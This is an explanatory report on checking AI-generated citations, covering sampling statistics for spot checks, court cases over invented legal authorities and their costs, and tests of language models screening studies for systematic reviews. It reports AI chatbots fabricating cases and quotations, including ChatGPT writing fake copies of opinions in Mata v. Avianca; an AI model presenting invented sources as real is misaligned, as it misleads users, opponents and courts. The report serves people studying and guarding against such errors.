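If a share p of a long list is faulty, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n checks without a fault, the checker can be 95% confident that the fault rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none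 of their patients has had a complication.

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 15% after 20 clean checks. The rule slightly overstates the limit when the sample is a large part of the list. For 20 clean checks out of 100 references, the exact formula gives a limit of 12 fakes rather than 15. Lowering the limit to 1% on a long list takes about 300 clean checks.

The upper limit is not the best estimate, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should also use what they already know about the rate. Suppose 17% of pairs failed in earlier reports from the same system, and a reader counts that experience as 10 checks with 1.7 faults. After 20 clean checks, the combined record is 1.7 faults in 30, or about 6%. The reader would then expect 8 or 9 faulty pairs in 150, but would allow for about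 22 if planning repairs from the 15% limit.

Background knowledge can also reduce the sample. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes auditors who expect to find nothing wrong and clients who balk at checking 300 items. It shows that auditors can check far fewer if their calculation includes the evidence that the inventory is sound. This might suit a reference list that a careful author exported from a library database, but not one that a language model wrote from memory, because the evidence from such lists is a reason to check more.

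### Checkers who miss faults

All these figures assume the checker recognises every fault in the sample. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling*, a US government laboratory's guide to finding contamination in buildings, uses the same formula and lists this among its assumptions.

If a report has two fake references, a checker who looks up every reference and catches 90% of fakes has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of catching both, and a 19% chance of missing at least one. If the same checker looks up only a random 78 of 100 references, the chance of missing both is 9%, compared with 5% for a checker who catches every fake they look up. The checker who catches 90% would need to look up 87 references to bring that chance below 5%. A second checker who also catches 90% would reduce the 19% to 2% if the two made unrelated mistakes, but two programs that search the same databases probably make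 some of the same mistakes.

Support checks are less reliable. Working alone, the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues caught between 53% and 73% of planted errors. If a reader catches 60%, the rule of three becomes 3/(0.6 × n), so finding no errors in 20 pairs is compatible with an error rate as high as 25%.

Long sessions lower sensitivity further. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues saw annotators concentrate well on the first several claims and then do worse as they made more decisions. Even so, checking every pair can find more faults than checking a small sample carefully. A reader who checks a third of the pairs with 90% sensitivity finds 30% of the faults, while one who checks them all with 60% sensitivity finds 60%. Starting with the claims that matter most is a better response to fatigue than checking fewer pairs.

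### Choosing what to check

According to NIST, Harold Dodge, who helped popularise acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspections should be larger and stricter for more important characteristics and for goods of poorer quality. Huang and colleagues applied both ideas to deep research reports, some of which contained hundreds of claims.

They rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5. Level 5 claims are essential to the report's thesis, level 4 claims are evidence that directly supports them, level 3 claims are secondary evidence, level 2 claims are minor context and level 1 claims are irrelevant. Their example quotas take 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, they were more likely to sample claims that an AI agent had marked as unsupported or doubtful.

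The Nature analysis by Naddaf and Quill shows how much a risk ranking can help. Of the 100 publications that software had ranked as most suspicious, 65 had invalid references. A random sample of 100 would have included only one or two of those 65. But a ranking can't show that the other publications have no invalid references.

A sample weighted towards risky claims also overstates the error rate unless the checker corrects for it. Suppose software flags 30 of a report's 150 pairs. The checker examines all 30 and finds 12 faulty, then examines 24 of the other 120 and finds one faulty. The raw rate is 13 in 54, or 24%. But the 24 unflagged pairs are only a fifth of the 120, so one faulty pair among them suggests about five in all. Adding the 12 flagged faults gives an estimate of 17 faulty pairs in 150, or 11%.

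Errors may also cluster by source. Suppose the 150 pairs cite 40 sources, and the report cites two of them four times each and misrepresents them every time. A random sample of 40 pairs has an 8% chance of missing all eight faulty pairs, while a sample with one pair from every source always includes a faulty pair from each of the two misrepresented sources. With the times assumed earlier, the second sample takes about 35 minutes longer because the reader must open all 40 sources instead of about 28. When a pair fails, the reader should check the other claims that cite the same source.

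Claims from the same report are correlated, so Huang and colleagues treated whole reports, not claims, as the independent units when they calculated margins of error. Their agent beat GPT-Researcher by 14.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 to 23.3, which is wide for a test with 621 claims. You learn more about a system's reliability by checking ten claims in each of 15 reports than by checking 150 claims in one.

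The reader shouldn't fill the random part of a sample with references chosen because they look familiar or are free to read. Language models rarely get famous works wrong, so a familiar title is among the least likely to be fake. Researchers take similar shortcuts. Of the 15 studies in the main analysis of *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, only one chose its journals at random.

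### When to widen the check

A checker can decide how much to check after seeing the results of a first sample. In a two-stage plan from a US regulation on inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the inspector examines 228 containers and, if the result is unclear, 288 more. The lot passes if the combined 516 have three defects or fewer. The equipment maker Keyence describes another scheme, called rectifying inspection, in which a batch that fails its sample gets a full inspection.

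For references, that scheme might mean looking up 20 out of 100, then the other 80 if any of the 20 is fake. If the list has 20 fakes, the first sample almost always finds one, and on average only 0.1 fakes remain. With 2 fakes, an average of 1.3 remain, and with 5 fakes, 1.6 remain. The scheme leaves the most fakes on average when the list starts with four or five, which is enough to matter but too few for a sample of 20 to find one reliably.

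For support checks, widening after the first fault has the opposite problem. If 12 of 120 pairs are faulty, a sample of 30 contains at least one of them 97% of the time, so the reader nearly always ends up checking everything. Human authors get about one quotation in six wrong, so even a respectable review would fail. A rule that tolerates some faults is more useful. If the reader widens the check only after finding four or more faults in 30 pairs, the results are:

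| Faulty pairs among 120 | Chance of widening the check |
|---|---|
| 6 (5%) | 3% |
| 12 (10%) | 35% |
| 24 (20%) | 91% |

This rule separates good reports from bad ones fairly well. The tolerance should cover only minor faults, such as a slightly wrong number of patients. An invented statistic is a reason to widen the check even if it is the only fault in the sample.

### Sampled and full checking compared

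Studies that compare checking a sample of citations with checking all of them are hard to find. In the closest test, Huang and colleagues recalculated the results of their three review rounds as if the specialists had settled only a random share of their disputes with the AI agents and left the other verdicts unchanged. Accuracy on the hidden claims started at 60.8%.

| Share of disputes reviewed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
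|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

In the first round, reviewing half of the disputes gave a little over half of the full improvement. Random sampling should produce about that result, since each unreviewed dispute leaves a possible error in place. By the third round, reviewing 75% of disputes was almost as good as reviewing all of them. At that rate, a dispute that persisted through all three rounds had a 1.6% chance of never being reviewed. The final results for 75% and full review differed by only two of the 143 hidden claims, which could easily be due to chance.

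The test results therefore support doing several partial checks rather than one, provided each draws a new sample. They are weaker evidence about a reader's first spot check, because an agent had already selected the verdicts to review. The later rounds also used better agents, so the gains across a row don't come only from repetition.

### A mixed policy

Fabricated references are quick to check for but, in most published lists, too rare to find by sampling. Misattributions are common enough to measure with a sample, and checking for them takes most of the time. This suggests checking that every reference exists, then checking the support for every decisive claim (levels 4 and 5 on the scale used by Huang and colleagues) and for a random sample of the other claims.

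*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) proposes nearly the same policy for examiners of student dissertations. Examiners would check the existence and bibliographic details of every reference, much as universities run every dissertation through plagiarism software. They would then check whether the sources support a sample of claims that favours central ones, which is less strict than checking every central claim.

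They tested the first part, but not the support check, on 100 citations from student dissertations. Ten of these were invented references and ten had corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented references but only "several" of the corrupted ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged nine of the invented references and missed one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. The paper doesn't report how many of the 80 sound references the models flagged. Even ten out of ten is weak evidence, because Claude's true miss rate could be as high as 26% by an exact version of the rule of three.

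Larger audits show that checking every reference is feasible, although people still have to review what the software can't settle. Janse van Rensburg ran an agent on 1,369 references in six documents, and it verified an average of 76.8% per document. It also found 48 citations in the text that had no entry in the reference list. Checking only the list would miss these, so an existence check should also compare the list with the text. At ICLR 2026, software screened every citation and flagged some in about 1,000 manuscripts, according to Naddaf and Quill. Kim and colleagues add that the conference reported a significant false-positive rate.

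Suppose that in the example report, which has 40 sources and 150 pairs, 30 pairs concern decisive claims and 15 pairs are faulty, including 3 of the decisive ones. Under the policy, the reader looks up all 40 references, checks the 30 decisive pairs and 30 of the other 120, and runs open searches for 5 of the 15 claims that no single source settles. This takes about 9 hours instead of 20. A reader who recognises every fault finds 6 of the 15 faulty pairs on average, including all 3 decisive ones. Checking 60 pairs at random also finds 6 on average, but misses at least one of the decisive faults 94% of the time.

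With a sensitivity of 80%, the reader catches all three decisive faults only 51% of the time. If a second person with the same sensitivity also reads the 30 decisive pairs, the chance rises to 88%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. The second reading takes two more hours, which is probably a better use of the time than checking another 30 minor pairs.

The other 120 pairs still need a spot check, because few wrong quotations are trivial. Baethge and Jergas recommend spot checks to editors, reviewers and readers. If a sample of 30 has no faults, as many as nine of the other 90 pairs could still be faulty.

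## What do invented cases cost the courts?

Lawyers can't settle for a spot check, as the reader of a research report can, because professional rules make them responsible for every citation in the documents they file in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025) reports that in *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a California appeal court agreed with two earlier rulings that "attorneys must check every citation to make sure the case exists". When lawyers skip this work, their opponents and the judge have to do it. Courts sometimes make the lawyers pay for it, and those orders are rare direct evidence of what checking costs.

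### Four checks on a legal citation

In countries such as the United States and England, courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite past cases to show what the law is. A US citation gives the case's name, then the volume, series and first page of the decision in the printed reports. For example, "678 F. Supp. 3d 443" means page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement. Some citations add a pincite, the exact page of the passage the lawyer relies on.

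A checker has to confirm that the case exists, that it contains any words quoted from it, that it supports the lawyer's point, and that no later court has overruled it. The last check requires a citator, an index that lists later decisions citing a case and marks those that overturned or weakened it.

| Check | Where to look | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | CourtListener, Westlaw or Lexis | Anyone (CourtListener) or subscribers (the other two) |
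| The quotation is in it | The decision, at the cited page | Anyone with a copy, but free copies may lack page numbers |
| It holds what the lawyer claims | The decision itself | Anyone with a copy and the ability to read a judgment |
| It is still good law | A citator, such as KeyCite on Westlaw or Shepard's on Lexis | Subscribers |

CourtListener is a free collection of court records run by the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit. Its lookup service matches citations against more than 18 million on file, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), which the Free Law Project published. The nonprofit is also building a free citator, which it is testing on a set of good and bad law compiled with more than 80 volunteer experts.

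The lawyer in *Schlichter* blamed clerical errors for four false citations, and the court didn't believe him. He would have found the problem if he had searched by volume and page, which would have shown that no such cases existed, or searched by name and read the real cases that came up, which didn't support his arguments.

A failed search on CourtListener doesn't prove that a case is fake. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that CourtListener returned no result for 132 sound citations in their test documents. About a fifth of the decisions their software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Commercial databases fill many of these gaps but can charge up to $100 per query. People without a lawyer, who are the least likely to know that a chatbot can invent cases, usually can't afford that.

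### From one case to more than 2,300

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

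Castel attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the fake case's full text and linked the citations inside it, some of which were also fake. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the fake case, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer. The outcome is worse in scholarly databases, where authors can copy an invented reference without anyone marking it as false.

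In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on false material from AI. His database also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. It held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

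Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, gives the most detailed breakdown, based on the database file it downloaded on 12 October 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives figures from about the same time for the year and the kind of fault.

| Group | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 of 2,184 | 68% |
| US cases involving people without a lawyer | 885 of 1,492 | 59% |
| US cases involving lawyers | 587 of 1,492 | 39% |
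| Cases from 2026 | 1,264 of 2,203 | 57% |
| Cases citing a real authority for something it doesn't support | 933 of 2,203 | 42% |

US court records are unusually easy to search, so the US share partly reflects where Charlotin can look. In June 2026 the database had 173 cases from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Lee's separate British list, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), had reached 76 by September, including suspected cases.

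The Canadian figure is a reason to doubt that free access alone solves the problem. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers nearly all decisions since 2001, and one tribunal remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Yet Canada, with about an eighth of the US population, had nearly a sixth as many cases. Free access may also help Canadian courts notice more fakes, so the comparison doesn't show that Canadians file more of them.

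Of the 3,609 individual errors analysed by the company LawDistrict, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Demir's figure for misrepresentation is higher (42%) because he counts court cases that contain at least one such error rather than individual errors.

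Few of these cases involve outdated law. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough counts of just over 30 cases with outdated advice and 15 with repealed laws, out of about 1,800. The counts may be low because courts don't connect this fault with AI, since lawyers cited overruled cases long before chatbots existed.

The database can't show how common any of these faults are in court filings. In *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025), Charlotin says, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." A case is also listed only if the judge wrote about the problem in a decision and Charlotin found that decision. He appears to find more cases than Lexis or Westlaw. In early June 2026 he listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning notice on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

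### Is the problem shrinking?

The number of cases grew rapidly until early 2026. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by mid-October. But the worldwide total fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and told Robert that he doesn't consider the number of cases large.

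Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds cases discovered late. His database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By November, it listed 1,841 cases dated before July. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 1,630 of those dated from 17 May or earlier, so about 175 had been missing in May. The fall from the first to the third quarter is only 86 cases. If about 175 cases are missing now, mostly from recent months, the true decline could be much smaller or even zero.

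### Who pays for the checking?

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) put a dollar figure on the opponent's and the judge's time. In this California insurance dispute, two law firms filed a ten-page brief prepared with AI. Nine of its 27 citations were wrong, according to Above the Law (2025). Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling part of the case as a special master, a person appointed to do some of a judge's work. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that he at first believed the cases were real and "almost" put them into an order. He noticed the problem when he tried to look them up.

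According to Berman, Wilner pointed out some of the errors, and the firms submitted a corrected brief that still contained false citations. Wilner then struck out the brief, refused the claimants' request for disclosure of evidence, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (Mealey's, 2025) breaks this down into $26,100 for the special master's fees and $5,000 for the defence.

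That is about $3,500 for each wrong citation, but most of it can't have gone on looking up cases. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, the defence's $5,000 would buy ten hours. If it takes ten minutes to establish that a case doesn't exist, as assumed earlier for fabricated references, nine searches take an hour and a half. The rest of the time would go on letters, arguments about what to do and a second round of checking. Wilner's fees are the more unusual evidence, because in most cases a salaried judge does this work without billing for it.

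In the English case of *Ayinde* (2025), the opposing party checked the citations. A homeless man with kidney disease was suing the London Borough of Haringey for housing, and his lawyers' statement of August 2024 cited five cases that didn't exist. A deputy judge allowed the claim to proceed that October. The fakes were discovered only in February 2025, when a new council employee asked for copies. Ritchie (2025), the judge who heard the dispute about costs, sets out these events in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*.

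The council asked for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay personally for costs that their misconduct caused. Ritchie found the lawyers' conduct "improper and unreasonable and negligent", according to Hausfeld's *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA*. But he ordered the council to pay £13,500 towards the claimant's costs because it had ignored the court's directions, and the claimant had already got his housing. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

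Just reading the authorities can also be expensive. The claimant's solicitors charged £1,294 for going through the council's bundle. Ritchie thought this was the barrister's job and reduced the solicitors' fees, so the figure is what they claimed rather than what the court considered reasonable.

The highest US total awarded in a case involving a lawyer is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases but left in the legal statements those cases were meant to support, and it called this a cover-up. In September 2026, a federal judge removed a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the opponent's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

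These are exceptions. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers had a payment of more than $1, and the median of those payments was $3,000. The payments include both fines and compensation, so not all of them reflect time spent checking, and the database doesn't record hours. In the other 429 cases, opponents may have paid for the checking themselves. This is even more likely when the filer has no lawyer. Hiltzik reports that judges seldom fine these filers, though they may dismiss their cases.

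Judges regularly complain about the time involved. In the words of NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York appeal court warned that opponents and courts may spend "countless hours separating fact from fiction". Some judges also cite invented cases themselves. US judges withdrew orders of their own in 2025, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, since updated) cites a tracker that attributed 16 of 1,345 incidents to judges by April 2026. An invented case in an order is more serious than one in a brief because the parties have to obey the order.

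### How reliable are legal research tools?

In an early test, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots about US federal cases. The rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Companies then sold research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering, and advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. A Stanford team tested several of these tools and reported in 2025 that they still gave false information in response to 17% to 33% of queries.

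Those products have changed since, so the Stanford figures are out of date. Charlotin compared the companies' past and present marketing and found that most of the main ones had overclaimed and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). But lawyers have continued to file errors from specialist tools. Of the 117 US lawyer cases that name a tool, about 30 to 40 involved one sold to lawyers. These numbers don't show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one and most of the entries don't name a tool.

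Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and page reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

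These rates are per citation, while the Stanford rates are per query, so 6.57% can't be compared directly with 17%. If each citation in a document had a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, about half of all documents with ten citations would contain at least one false citation. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which take longer to look up, so a checker can have more work even when the rate falls.

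None of this measures whether models cite real cases correctly. Demir tested one part of that problem with passages from US court opinions. In each passage, a court cites a case and states its holding, the legal point that the case decided. Demir removed the holding and asked ten models to choose it from a list of five. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the list left out the holding, so the correct answer was "none of these".

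The six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. The lowest rate was Gemini 3.8 Flash's, although it had been right 88% of the time when the correct answer was always available. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in 30%. But when the correct holding was listed, Jev answered "none of these" 26% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the text-generating models. An unnecessary lookup usually does a lawyer less harm than a wrong citation, so Jev may be worth the extra work. The test used short passages without the cited decisions, and a tool that can open the decision should do better.

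### Do rules and sanctions help?

US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, from bans on AI-written filings to requirements that lawyers disclose AI use. Some newer rules concern the citations themselves. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, and a Texas proposal would also cover quotations and holdings. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule and decided against it.

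Lawyers already had to get their citations right, so certification mainly reminds them of that duty and makes it harder to plead ignorance. It may help people without lawyers more if it includes a warning that chatbots invent cases. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice said that AI is spreading into so much legal software that disclosure rules would require lawyers to label everything. A judge could then no longer use the label to decide which filings to check.

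English courts have put more responsibility on senior lawyers. In June 2025, the High Court considered *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case, under its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court (Sharp, 2025). In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator (Stephenson Harwood, *Law and error*). It did not start contempt proceedings in either case, but told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" (New Law Journal, *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases*, 2025).

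Penalties vary widely for similar errors. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that a lesser sanction might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a Seventh Circuit majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of errors and wanted sanctions. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 cases in *After the Hallucination* and found that candour, delay and concealment often affected the penalty. This gives lawyers a reason to confess quickly, which saves the court some work, but the opponent has usually done the checking by the time they do.

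The evidence that penalties deter anyone is weak. *Mata* was famous by mid-2023, and the number of similar US cases involving lawyers rose every year afterwards. AI use grew too, so the share of AI-assisted filings that cite invented cases could have fallen while the total rose. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

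The decline during 2026, if it is real, doesn't settle the question either. Charlotin credits better models, but the newest model Liu and colleagues tested dates from 2025, so their results can't confirm that explanation. New rules and heavier penalties arrived in the same months and could also explain the decline. A fair test would compare courts that adopted a rule with similar courts that didn't, and need the number of filings in each.

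In one Louisiana case, a lawyer filed errors despite knowing the risk. A law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and submitted the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

### Could courts check citations automatically?

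Software could spare clerks and opponents some of this work by checking each filing when it arrives. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and added 300 statements of holdings written by language models. They tested several AI checkers on 390 of the 1,300 items. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, a commercial agent running on Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right.

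About a quarter of the citations in the full set were faulty. Most real filings probably have fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong pincites (citations to a specific page), largely because free databases often lack page numbers. The paper's conclusion nevertheless calls misrepresented holdings the hardest fault to detect.

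The checkers also differed in how they treated real cases that CourtListener lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those citations as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A court that rejected filings on this evidence would turn away people who cited real but obscure cases. The number of steps needed is another obstacle for long filings. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and excerpts averaged three or four citations. At that rate, the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected, with more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps.

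Just looking up every citation would be much cheaper, and the court could ask the filer for copies of any cases it couldn't find. Such a request exposed the fake cases in *Ayinde*. But in *Mata*, the lawyers responded with copies that ChatGPT had written, so a clerk would also have to confirm that each copy came from a court or a legal publisher.

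## Can AI screening and data extraction in systematic reviews be trusted?

Systematic reviewers have a professional duty to check what they rely on, and their standards often require two people to do it. In the best published tests, language models match or beat people at choosing studies and extracting their data, but few of those tests show that the result would hold for a new review.

### Why reviewers work in pairs

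A systematic review answers a question, such as whether walking lowers blood pressure, using all the studies that meet criteria set in advance. The team searches several databases and screens the titles and abstracts of the records it finds, often thousands. It then reads the full text of the remaining records and decides which studies to include. From each included study, it extracts data such as the number of participants and the size of the effect. It also rates the study's risk of bias, meaning how much flaws in its design could distort the result. Many reviews end with a meta-analysis, which combines the results into one estimate. The process often takes more than a year, according to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

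Two people usually screen studies and extract data separately, then compare their answers to catch each other's mistakes. Cochrane's standards make this mandatory for outcome data and "highly desirable" for study characteristics, according to its training slides.

In screening, missing a relevant study is much worse than keeping an irrelevant one. Someone will read the irrelevant study's full text and discard it, which takes a few minutes. Nobody looks again at an excluded study, and if it was large or its result differed from the others, the review may reach the wrong conclusion.

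A model's sensitivity means little unless we also know how much reading it saves. A fair comparison fixes the sensitivity, often at 95%, and calculates

work saved = share of records set aside − (1 − sensitivity).

The measure subtracts 5% because a person who read a random 95% of the records would skip 5% of the reading and still find, on average, 95% of the relevant studies. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It keeps 190 relevant records and 1,960 irrelevant ones, and excludes the other 7,850. The work saved is 78.5% − 5% = 73.5%.

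Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small models rate each record on a scale. A team can lower the cut-off rating until the model finds enough of the relevant studies, but can measure how many it finds only on records that people have already screened.

### How many relevant studies do models find?

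The best published result comes from otto-SR, a program built by a team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto. It uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, and had not been released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Cao's team compared its screening decisions with those in five systematic reviews after full-text screening, and had graduate-level researchers do the same screening.

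Five other tests cover a wider range of models and results:

- *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tried six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 23 Cochrane reviews.
- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tried three models on five reviews, two of which were still under way.
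- *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model to screen* used GPT-4o on a living review (one whose authors keep adding new studies) of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure.
- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* ran 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models for four reviews.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* tested two Llama models on a sample that the authors had screened by hand.

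| Screener | Reviews and records | Sensitivity | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 5 reviews, 32,357 records | 96.7% | Specificity 97.9% |
| People in the otto-SR test | The same 5 reviews | 81.7% | Specificity 98.1% |
| Best combinations of model and prompt | 23 Cochrane reviews, 119,695 records | 75.6% to 100% | Precision 0.4% to 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 reviews, 11,389 records | 90% to 100% | 62% to 97% less to read |
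| Qwen 2.5 | The same 5 reviews | 77% to 89% | 76% to 99% less to read |
| GPT-4o | 1 living review, 11,939 records and two updates | 100% of studies finally included | 65% to 85% less to read |
| Llama and Mistral, average of all prompts | 4 reviews | 83.6% | Specificity 36.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout | Sample from 1 review | 67.5% and 80% | Judged unfit to exclude studies alone |

People's scores in these tests are surprisingly low. Cao's conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes the human side as a "traditional dual human" workflow, which missed 18.3% of the relevant studies. In the test on Cochrane reviews, the best human sensitivity on a set of 800 records was 77.5%. But both tests treat the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so they measure how well one group of people agrees with another. Reviewers who know their topic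 well and wrote the criteria themselves may do better than people recruited for a test.

The choice of reference standard matters just as much when testing models. GPT-4o found every study that ended up in the living review, but its recall of the records that people had kept after reading the title and abstract ranged from 58% to 100%, depending on the update. People keep doubtful records at that stage and discard many of them after reading the full text, so the lower figure is less alarming than it looks.

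Precision, the share of kept records that are relevant, falls sharply in real searches. On the 800-record set, which balanced relevant and irrelevant records, the best model's precision was 92.7%. On full search results it was at most 9.6%, because relevant records are rare there. A person would have to read about 10 kept records to find one relevant study in the best case, and about 250 in the worst.

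Cao's team also ran otto-SR on the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal, with 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review. The middle half of reviews ranged from 0 to 0.25, so it probably missed at least one study in about three of the 12. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, because the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. The new data made an effect statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

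Cao calls this "superhuman performance" and says otto-SR did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. The wording in the paper's conclusion is only "high performance". Two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the data behind the new meta-analyses, and the two days probably don't include their time.

The weaker results mostly come from open models that were less capable than GPT-4.1, so they don't contradict otto-SR's results. But they do show that using a language model doesn't guarantee good screening. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of earlier work, concludes that language models can't yet screen on their own as reliably as systematic reviews require.

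### Had the models already seen the answers?

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, ask their audience to compare two medical students, one who scored 95% on an exam after seeing a leaked copy and one who scored 68% without cheating. A published review lists the studies it included, so a model trained on that review may likewise have seen the answers before it is tested on them.

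The 12 Cochrane reviews were already published when Cao's team repeated them, so GPT-4.1's training data may have included some of them. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with newer models, because it tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a published Cochrane review. Memory of a review can't explain how otto-SR found eligible studies that the review had missed, but it could raise the measured sensitivity for the studies the review had listed.

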